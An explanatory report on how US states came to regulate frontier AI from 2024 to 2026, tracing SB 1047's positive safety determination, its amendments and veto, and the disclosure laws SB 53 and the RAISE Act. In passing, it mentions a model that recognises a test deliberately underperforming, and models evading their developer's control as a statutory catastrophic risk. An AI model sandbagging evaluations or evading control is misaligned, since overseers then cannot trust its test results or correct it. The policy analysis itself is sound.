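# From SB 1047's positive safety determination to disclosure laws: how US states came to regulate frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

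## What do these laws cover, and what kinds of proof can a law ask for?

Frontier AI laws are American state statutes that regulate the companies training the largest general-purpose AI models, the models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and replaced its text in March 2026. Illinois has since passed its own law. The California and New York statutes both grew out of SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As introduced, SB 1047 would have required developers to determine, before training a powerful model, whether they could rule out dangerous abilities. The laws that passed mostly require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

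These laws target extreme harms. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring tools or deepfakes.

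### Drawing the line with computing power and money

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most powerful models needs a test that companies can apply themselves, preferably before they build anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a fixed value, and give more scrutiny to whoever is above it. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer count towards the total, so a company can't avoid the threshold by calling part of its training a modification.

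Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a company would need roughly ten thousand of the chips running nonstop for a year to reach 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler argue for counting operations, although the worry is about what a model can do. They rely partly on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer errors, which tends to go with greater ability. Timing matters at least as much, because a company budgets its compute before training starts but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can count users only after release. A cloud provider can also check the compute figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, the rule does not affect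 small firms.

Training compute is still a crude proxy for a model's ability. Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and the California working group came to much the same view. Training methods improve, so a given level of ability needs less compute each year. Developers can also add ability after training by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it runs. The same paper lists the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and finds that neither counts compute spent on running a model. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows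 every year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) was 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

Drafters have tried to close this gap. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of one above the threshold. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 added models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Neither provision is in current law. A law could instead define the frontier by comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, covers systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on general benchmarks. That definition adjusts automatically as the state of the art advances, but a company can't be sure whether it will cover a planned model.

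The laws also use money to decide what they regulate and how heavily, based on either the cost of the model or the revenue of the company. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The June 2025 RAISE text, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used a similar test, with compute priced at average American cloud rates. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act instead place the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

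This revenue test is in some tension with the advice of the working group, which cautioned against sorting companies by general measures of size. The group worried that such a rule would cover big firms from other industries that do only a little AI work. That worry has little force here, because the compute test comes first. The group also warned that a small company can build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. This objection does apply to SB 53, since a company with modest revenue is exempt from most of the law even if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In the bill's findings, California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the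 definitions every year, though only the legislature can make them.

### Four duties a law can impose

After defining who is covered, a law has to say what they must do. Legislators have used four kinds of duty, which are easiest to tell apart by applying each to the same imaginary company. Suppose the company has trained a model and tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results were inconclusive.

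Under a duty to show safety before acting, the company bears the burden of proof and can't go ahead on ordinary terms until it has resolved doubts about safety. SB 1047 began close to this position with its "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) records that a developer would have certified this determination under penalty of perjury.

A duty of reasonable care leaves the company free to release the model if a careful developer with the same inconclusive result would have done so, perhaps after more tests or with tighter filters. Usually nobody examines whether the company took reasonable care until someone has been hurt and sues. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code already imposes this duty on everyone, making people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". A frontier AI law that required only reasonable care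 would therefore add little in principle, but it could let the state step in earlier. The June 2025 RAISE text moved in that direction by banning deployment of a model where that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require large frontier developers to follow their own published plans, so whether a company has complied depends on what its plan says. If the plan says that an inconclusive biological test blocks release, releasing the model after such a test breaks the law, but if it leaves the decision to a senior executive, the company complies as long as that executive approves. This approach gives a state an enforceable promise without requiring it to write technical standards in a field that has few, though a vague plan is easier to comply with than a precise one.

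Disclosure is the least demanding of the four. The company may release the model as long as it publishes a summary of what its assessment found, even if the result was inconclusive. Customers, journalists and legislators must then judge from the company's own summary whether the risk is acceptable. The penalties are for failing to disclose and for making false statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But the bill sets no standard that the disclosed results must meet, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

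### What a safety case is

A safety case is the most developed way of showing that something is safe before using it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The best-known example is offshore oil. In July 1988 an accident destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The regulations that followed implemented some of the main recommendations of the public inquiry and introduced safety cases from 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety in Britain. Suppose an operator claims that its crew would survive a gas leak. Its safety case has to explain why (detectors find the leak,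 valves cut off the gas, the living quarters hold out until rescue), give the evidence for each step and state the conditions under which the reasoning holds, such as a maximum crew size. A valve test would show only that the valve closed, and a company safety manual would give staff on every platform instructions without showing that following them is enough on this one.

The same distinction applies to AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that a developer's safety framework is a policy for the whole company, while a safety case concerns one system and presumes it unsafe until the argument is persuasive. The case must show that the company followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Their sketch for a then-current model set a target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand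 or more deaths, and argued that the model lacked the ability to cause such harm. They offered the sketch as an illustration and did not vouch for its soundness.

A safety case does not guarantee safety, even in the industries that know the method best. HSE's guidance in *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* states that accepting a case "does not mean that the installation is safe", only that the document contains a reasoned case. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that the method works, though practitioners mostly think it does. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases so far tend to gather tests at the end and conclude that a model is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Engineers trust an aircraft engine, they argue, because of decisions made throughout its design, of which testing is only one part. If they are right, a law that required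 a safety case only at release could produce documents that give little assurance of safety. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a safety case.

### From bill to enforceable law

These bills changed a great deal before they were signed. In California, a bill goes through committees in each house, where its author often accepts amendments to win votes or quiet opponents. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists more than a dozen such amendments, including ones that removed independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

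When both houses have passed the same text, the legislature enrols the bill, preparing the final version for the governor, who can sign or veto it. A veto stands unless two-thirds of each house vote to override it. A signed bill gets a chapter number among the year's statutes. SB 53 became chapter 138 of 2025 on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, with changes the two sides have agreed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that way on 19 December 2025, writing in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) that she did so "on the basis of this agreement". The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced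 it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the December text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the new start date as 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the RAISE Act written before spring 2026 may include duties that no longer exist.

In both states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces the law and can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty. Members of the public can't sue under either state's disclosure rules, although ordinary negligence law still applies. The size of a fine therefore matters less than whether the attorney general's office has the staff to bring a case and is willing to do so.

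The remaining complication is that a valid federal law can override, or pre-empt, a state one. In December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws he considered burdensome.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| 2 April 2024 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears SB 1047, with the positive safety determination still in it |
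| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes the expert working group |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; California's working group publishes its final report |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws (11 December); Hochul signs the RAISE Act (19 December) |
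| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment that replaces the RAISE Act's text |
| December 2026 | SB 53 is in force; the RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, also the deadline for California's first official recommendations on the definitions |

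## What was SB 1047's positive safety determination?

A positive safety determination was a developer's formal conclusion that an AI model had no ability that could help bring about a catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text of SB 1047 that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, required a developer to work out whether it could reach that conclusion before it started training a covered model. If it could, it sent a certificate to a new state office and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model, but it had to follow a long list of precautions and try again to make the determination once the model existed.

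Few if any models of the time would have been covered. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest had been trained with about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. An alternative test covered models with benchmark scores similar to those of a model trained at the threshold. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, published soon after the bill appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, counted at most three models that might meet this test. The determination applied only to models that a developer trained from scratch. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model, or built it into an app, had a "derivative model" and did not need a determination.

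### What the developer had to rule out

The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It also had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for possible changes to the model after training.

A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of four kinds of harm: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; or some other threat of comparable severity. An ability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", so a model that repeated the contents of a chemistry textbook would not fail the determination for that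 reason. Because the comparison was with having no covered model at all, a developer couldn't defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor already sold one just as dangerous.

The dollar figures were hard for testers to use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, told the committee that $500 million of damage would be very hard to assess in preliminary testing and asked Wiener to drop the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. A tester can find out whether a model breaks into a simulated power company, but estimating what the real attack would cost means guessing at the victim's defences, its backups and how long the outage would last.

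The bill included a margin for safety because, if a model fell just short of giving useful help with a weapon, a slightly better prompt or a few more weeks of work might close the gap. A model that came close therefore failed too. The bill set no figure for the margin, so developers would have chosen their own and, if they took the longer route through the bill, explained in writing how their tests allowed for it.

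The phrase "posttraining modifications" did the most to make the test strict. The bill defined it to include further training, access to tools or data, integration into other software and the removal of safeguards. A chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refused to would still count as having the capability, because someone might remove the refusals. Developers had to consider what outside experts could get the model to do if they tried to show it was dangerous. Mowshowitz welcomed this because people often make a finished model much more capable by connecting it to other software.

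But the definition set no upper limit on further training. With enough computing power, someone could turn almost any model into a far stronger one, and on a literal reading no developer could rule that out. To make the determination, a developer had to rely on the word "reasonably" and hope that a court would interpret it the same way.

### The shortcut and the certificate

In making its determination, a developer had to "incorporate all covered guidance". This included material from the state's new office and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. It also included industry best practice (such as the tests that comparable developers used), practices that academic or nonprofit experts commonly recognised, and standards from standards-setting organisations.

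The policy analyst Dean Ball mocked the breadth of this list in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, which he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week Wiener introduced the bill. He noted that developers had to follow all of these sources and wondered whether any would contradict each other. Mowshowitz replied that he read the bill as requiring developers to follow industry best practice, but to follow outside bodies' standards only where they were "applicable", which California would decide. Wiener defended the open wording, saying that nobody could yet list the right guidelines for a field that was still changing, but the committee's analysis called the language "arguably overly vague".

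The bill then let a developer make the determination by comparison. Its model had to be expected to score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a model that already had a positive safety determination or one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. If a stronger model is safe, a weaker one should be too. The wording left open whether a developer could use any other argument before training, but it is hard to think of one that would have worked, because a comparison is about the only evidence available for a model that doesn't exist yet.

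Mowshowitz supported the bill, but the shortcut worried him. A developer could hold down its model's scores on purpose, for example by leaving out relevant training data. It could also pick a comparison model whose maker had inflated its scores by training for the benchmarks, which he said happens all the time. A forecast made before training could be wrong, and a model that recognised a test might deliberately underperform. The benchmarks might also fail to measure the dangerous abilities. An amended text of 8 April, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), addressed some of these worries by adding that the model must not have greater general capability than the comparison model. But nobody had specified which benchmarks counted, and because the rule covered "all" of them, a developer could lose the shortcut over one noisy score.

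A developer that made the determination before training had to send the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its conclusion. It didn't have to wait for a reply.

### Mistakes

Developers certifying a model that doesn't exist yet have to make predictions, and some will be wrong. The introduced bill had only a harsh rule for this. Relying on an "unreasonable" determination did not excuse a developer from its other duties, and a determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. Developers had to keep up with others' findings, because a problem counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparably powerful model, the state office, the US AI Safety Institute (a federal testing body), or a testing organisation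 that the office or the institute cited.

The March 2024 version added a rule for good-faith errors. A developer that made one would count as having complied with the rules on the determination if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had taken the precautions required of developers without a determination.

This gave developers a reason to test a model promptly even after certifying it, but the 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the error. If a user found a way to get dangerous help from a model six months after release, the developer could no longer use the good-faith rule, and its position would depend on whether the original determination had been reasonable. The developer would have had a fair defence if nobody else had noticed the problem either.

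### Training without a determination

Developers that couldn't make the determination had to take precautions before training started and keep them up until they could. They had to protect the model against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, mattered most because anyone who copies them has the model. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down completely. The bill defined a full shutdown as covering copies in a person's custody, control or possession, and Mowshowitz objected that this would leave every other copy running in an emergency.

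The main document was the safety and security protocol. It had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would either not produce a model with a hazardous capability or have enough safeguards to prevent critical harm from such a capability. The introduced bill did not define reasonable assurance. In financial auditing, the phrase means a high level of confidence short of certainty.

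The protocol also had to specify which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing. It had to describe the conditions that would trigger a full shutdown and state its requirements objectively enough that a third party could readily check whether the developer had met them. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, review it every year, send the state a copy, and send any changes within ten business days.

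One item on the list barred developers from starting to train a model if there remained "an unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This clause would probably have stopped few training runs, because a developer could often argue that the risk of training was reasonable for a model that stays on a well-guarded company network.

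When training finished, the developer had to run the tests in its protocol and consider again whether it could make the determination. If it could, it had to send the state a certificate with its reasons, test methods and results. If it couldn't, it could still release the model, but only with reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model, or a modified version of it, to cause a critical harm. As far as reasonably possible, it also had to make sure that investigators could trace any such harm to the model and the user responsible. If an unreasonable risk of misuse remained, it could not release the model.

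A developer that released a model on these terms had to certify its compliance every year in a document signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The document had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough.

### How the rules would have worked for two companies

Suppose the March 2024 version had become law and the leading AI company plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The company expects the result to outperform every existing model, so it cannot make a positive safety determination by comparing the new model with a stronger one. It secures its systems, writes its safety protocol, sends the state a copy, judges that training carries no unreasonable risk, and starts training.

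Once the model is finished, the company brings in biologists and security specialists. They fine-tune the model, remove its refusals, connect it to other software and try to get it to help cause the harms the bill lists. If the model falls well short of enabling anything they couldn't have done without it, the company makes the determination, submits its methods and results, and can sell the model or publish its weights. If the model instead helps the biologists get most of the way to building a weapon, the company can't make the determination. It might still offer the model through its own servers, with filters and monitoring, as long as the remaining risk is reasonable. Publishing the weights would be very hard to justify, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

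Suppose a smaller rival, about a year behind, plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, also above the threshold. It forecasts that its model will score below the leader's certified one on every relevant benchmark, certifies that forecast under penalty of perjury, and starts training without a protocol or a shutdown system. If the finished model turns out to beat the leader's at programming, for example, the rival has 30 days to report the mistake and must stop running the model until it has taken the precautions it skipped.

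The arrangement spared the rival a lot of expense, but the rival's certificate was only as reliable as the leader's tests. Any mistake in those tests would carry over to every model certified by comparison with the leader's, and their developers might never look for the problem themselves. If the leader had found a hazardous capability, its model would have had no determination for the rival to rely on. The rival would then have had to find an older certified model that was still stronger than its own, or take all the precautions itself.

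### A safety case without an examiner

Like a safety case, the determination put the burden of proof on the developer and required a claim and the grounds for it. The claim, that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, was also the same as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case.

However, a safety case covers a system in its setting, and the determination ignored the setting. A model offered only to ten vetted hospitals, behind strict filters, had to pass the same test as one that anybody could download. The company's safeguards were considered only if the model failed the test, through the protocol and the conditions on release. The protocol was arguably closer to a safety case than the determination, since the developer had to explain in it why its precautions would be enough. A certificate based on the shortcut could be little more than the name of a stronger model and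 a forecast of benchmark scores.

SB 1047's certificates would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology, which would have had no power to approve or reject them. In Britain, by contrast, the Health and Safety Executive examines the safety case for an offshore oil platform and decides whether to accept it. After a test on a finished model, the certificate could have arrived as late as 30 days after release, when the public might already have been using the model.

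Under the bill, the division would also have issued guidance and standards, published anonymised reports of safety incidents, advised the attorney general on possible violations and charged developers fees to cover its costs. It would have had to review the annual certificates, but only developers without a positive safety determination had to file those. The section that created the division defined "positive safety determination" but did not otherwise use the term. The division could presumably have read the certificates developers filed for positive safety determinations and reported any that looked wrong to the attorney general, who could sue, but the bill did not require this.

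People on both sides objected to this design. Ball warned that the division's fees might be high enough to act as an implicit tax on AI development. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, called the division's remit "ambiguous and ambitious" in an article on the April committee hearing and warned that the division's tests could conflict with federal rules. It also thought AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

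The Future of Life Institute thought the oversight was too weak. It told the committee that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework" and proposed that the division audit developers or certify independent auditors to do it. The bill already required the division to accredit outside organisations that could check whether developers followed its standards, but developers did not have to hire them. The committee's staff agreed that independent audits "may be critical" and suggested that Wiener consider authorising or requiring them.

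### Could anyone rule out a danger before training?

The best-known objection to the determination, which Ball made in his first essay, was that it asked developers to prove a negative. Whether a model can help someone attack critical infrastructure depends partly on how well the owners have protected that infrastructure, which the developer can't know. To illustrate, Ball posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asked GPT-4, in broken English, for an email telling staff to reset their passwords. The model wrote a polished message that a hacker could have used to steal those passwords, and nothing in the request revealed that purpose. If a developer published a model's weights, people could also disable its safety features.

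The developer had to decide before training, which made the problem worse. Ball wrote that companies can forecast a model's rough benchmark scores, but that unpredicted abilities often emerge during training. He asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it hadn't built yet would never cause substantial harm. By April he had condensed the argument into an email, which the blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (Ball, 2024). In it he wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability, and he doubted that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple on such terms.

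Business groups made the same point. The Chamber of Commerce called the certainty the certificate required "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". It also led an industry coalition that told the committee the bill was a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it but could not train one until it had made the determination. The tech industry group Chamber of Progress complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to certify safety before testing began.

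The catch-22 was a misreading, because developers that couldn't make a positive safety determination could still train a model if they took the precautions. According to the committee's analysis, the bill required developers to determine whether they could make one. The analysis predicted that most would be unable to do so before training. Mowshowitz saw the determination as an "escape clause" that freed developers from the precautions if they could show they didn't need them.

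Ball's word "guarantee" went further than the bill, where the standard was what a developer could "reasonably exclude". His phishing email would probably not have counted. A fluent English speaker can write one in minutes, so it is hard to argue that $500 million of damage would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Mowshowitz thought critics were imagining a rule that a product could never be used for harm. He cited the shortcut, under which models behind the frontier could qualify automatically, as proof that no such rule existed. He overstated this a little, because a weaker model qualified only if the stronger one had its own determination or was manifestly safe and not covered by the bill.

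Mowshowitz largely agreed with Ball about timing, though. He wrote that if a model is worth training, its developer probably can't know in advance that it is safe. Both of them, and the committee, therefore expected that frontier companies would rarely be able to make the determination before training. They disagreed about how bad the alternative was.

Ball thought the precautions would mean months or perhaps years of process before training could start, followed by release conditions that no open model could meet. Mowshowitz thought that a leading company could train its model, keep it secure, test it and then certify it, and that almost nobody else would notice the law. He added that nobody was telling companies they couldn't train, "unless I am missing something". He had missed a clause that barred training where an unreasonable risk remained, although the developer would have been the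 first to judge that risk. The committee's analysis supported his view that the burden was manageable. It cited the promises that seven leading companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and protect unreleased weights.

Ball had a better case on open models, though he still exaggerated when he wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". A developer that made the determination could publish its model's weights. One that couldn't had to prevent misuse of the model and of any version that others built from it, which is close to impossible once people can download and alter it. Mowshowitz replied that this problem comes from open models themselves, since nobody knows how to make a dangerous one safe after publishing it. If he was right, the bill's effect on open models depended on how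 often developers could pass the test after training.

Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is hardest when the model is already close to having it. Testers can show that a model has an ability by eliciting it, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may have used the wrong approach. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defended later versions of SB 1047 against its critics, accepted that developers find it hard to draw out everything a frontier model can do and that good methods for doing so were still being developed. Testers can easily rule out serious help with a weapon if a model fails at basic laboratory tasks. They would struggle to do so if it already gives experts partial help, particularly if they must allow for a margin for safety and unlimited further training. The test would have cleared weak models quickly, while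 harder cases would have depended on the protocol and on what counted as an "unreasonable risk".

The fear of prison was less well founded, because in California a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating as true something they know to be false, as Brookings explained. Ball had written that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, and Chamber of Progress had pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison. In a reply quoted by Brookings, Wiener told two of the bill's opponents in Silicon Valley: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, because intent is hard to prove, though Brookings noted that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. A cautious executive might still have refused to sign a prediction about a model that didn't exist, but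 the company could then have taken the precautions and trained the model anyway.

On 16 April 2024, the Senate removed the wording behind the catch-22 complaint by amending the bill so that a developer "may", rather than "shall", determine whether a model qualifies. In that version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the positive safety determination became the "limited duty exemption".

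## How did SB 1047's test change during 2024?

The bill's limited duty exemption lasted nine weeks. In early June 2024 Wiener relaxed the standard a developer had to meet to claim it, and two weeks later he agreed to delete the exemption at an Assembly committee's request. Without it, every developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety plan and assess the model, however weak it looked. In August, partly in response to the AI company Anthropic, Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" requirement with "reasonable care", the standard in ordinary negligence law. The legislature passed that version at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

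Two services that track bills, LegiScan in *CA SB1047* (2024) and FastDemocracy (2024), between them list ten sets of amendments from March to August.

| Version | Test | Who had to be satisfied | What followed from failing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Before training, the developer must determine whether it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | The developer itself, which certifies its answer to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury | Training only under a list of precautions; release only with safeguards and without unreasonable risk |
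| 20 March | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, but a developer that certified wrongly in good faith has 30 days from the end of training to report it |
| 8 April | Unchanged, but a model that qualifies by comparison must also have no greater general capability than the other model | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 16 April (also 30 April and 16 May) | Same standard, now for an optional "limited duty exemption" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
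| 5 June | The developer can "provide reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 20 June | No exemption; every developer's protocol must give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, which certifies compliance to the Division; from 2028, also an accredited auditor | No commercial or public use or release; fines of up to 10% of development cost, or 30% for a repeat |
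| 3 July | Still reasonable assurance | The developer, which files its protocol with the Division | No release; the state can seek penalties even if nobody has been harmed |
| 19 and 22 August (final) | Every developer must take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, which signs a statement to the attorney general; an auditor once a year; a court if the attorney general sues | No release, and no use beyond training and testing, while the risk is unreasonable; fines only after harm or an imminent threat |

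### From excluding a possibility to giving assurance

Wiener made the April change himself, before the bill's second committee hearing. The old name had sounded like a certificate of safety, while the new one described the legal effect, which was that a developer whose model seemed harmless had fewer duties. He also shortened the list of guidance that Ball had mocked. The bill's 16 April text no longer required developers to follow practices recognised by academic and nonprofit experts, or the standards of standards-setting bodies. It still required them to follow guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, and the practices of comparable developers. The standard for qualifying for fewer duties stayed the same in this version and the next two.

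Wiener changed the test on 5 June. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended that day, let a developer claim the exemption if it could "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Ball and the business lobbies had complained for months that developers would have to guarantee that a model had no hazardous capability, and the definition ruled out that reading. But developers still had to allow for a margin for safety and for later modifications, so the new wording probably made little difference in practice.

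Another part of the same amendment helped companies more by narrowing the definition of a covered model. Wiener added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million, and dropped the alternative test, which covered models that performed as well as one above the compute threshold. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, Mowshowitz expected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the amount of compute needed for the law to apply would begin to rise.

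### An Assembly committee deletes the exemption

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In the Assembly, it went first to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The committee's staff proposed deleting the exemption for two reasons. First, developers had to judge a model before it existed. On this point the staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which was still calling the bill a catch-22. Second, the whole bill was based on the assumption that models above the compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset" of them.

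Neither reason was strong. The catch-22 argument still rested on a misreading, and since April a developer had not had to consider whether it qualified. On inherent risk, the staff conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless".

Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), and the committee approved the bill 8–0. The amendments removed the provision the Chamber of Commerce had attacked most, but the Chamber remained opposed. Its representative, Ronak Daylami, said the new structure was more straightforward but did very little to ease the Chamber's fundamental concerns, including "impossible pre-training requirements".

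The committee also changed what developers had to test for. Earlier versions required them to determine whether a model had a hazardous capability, regardless of their safeguards. The June text required them to determine whether the model, or a version made from it, posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". This left room for developers to count their filters and monitoring, and the final bill explicitly allowed testing to take safeguards into account. The committee dropped the margin for safety and the reference to outside experts trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, but developers still had to assess the risks from later modifications.

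It also dropped the rule that a harm counted only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The staff worried that this rule would excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have caused the same harm with a knife. Instead, they excluded harms caused by information that was already publicly accessible.

Some of the committee's changes made the bill stricter. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Committee staff looked the word up in Merriam-Webster and concluded that it arguably required developers only to try their best, so the committee replaced it with a flat prohibition. The committee also made outside audits compulsory, as the Future of Life Institute had urged in the spring. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited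 auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Neither the introduced bill nor the final one required an outsider's approval.

The amendments expanded the Frontier Model Division's powers, letting it accredit the auditors and, from 2027, adjust the compute thresholds. To keep the division accountable, the committee placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would choose three members, one each from academia, industry and the open-source community, and legislative leaders would choose the other two.

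### Did deleting the exemption make anyone safer?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the deletion was a mistake. In a comment added on 23 July to his post *Thoughts on SB-1047* (Greenblatt, 2024), he wrote that it probably made compliance "notably more expensive while not improving safety". A developer could still make what Greenblatt described as a safety case based on insufficient capability, arguing that its model was too weak to do serious harm, but it would also have to carry out the bill's other duties. He thought costs would rise substantially for some companies behind the frontier, which could no longer claim an exemption before training just because they were behind. Mowshowitz also thought the exemption had done an excellent job of sparing harmless models, and he complained that critics had "willfully" misrepresented it.

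The committee's staff had already answered part of this argument in their analysis, which called the bill's requirements "not onerous". The bill covered only models with more than $100 million of training compute, and its risk assessments broadly matched procedures that the companies already claimed to follow. This is a fair reply about the size of the burden, but it doesn't show that the requirements would have improved safety. If a company a year behind the leader had a harmless model, it would still have had to pay for work that protected nobody.

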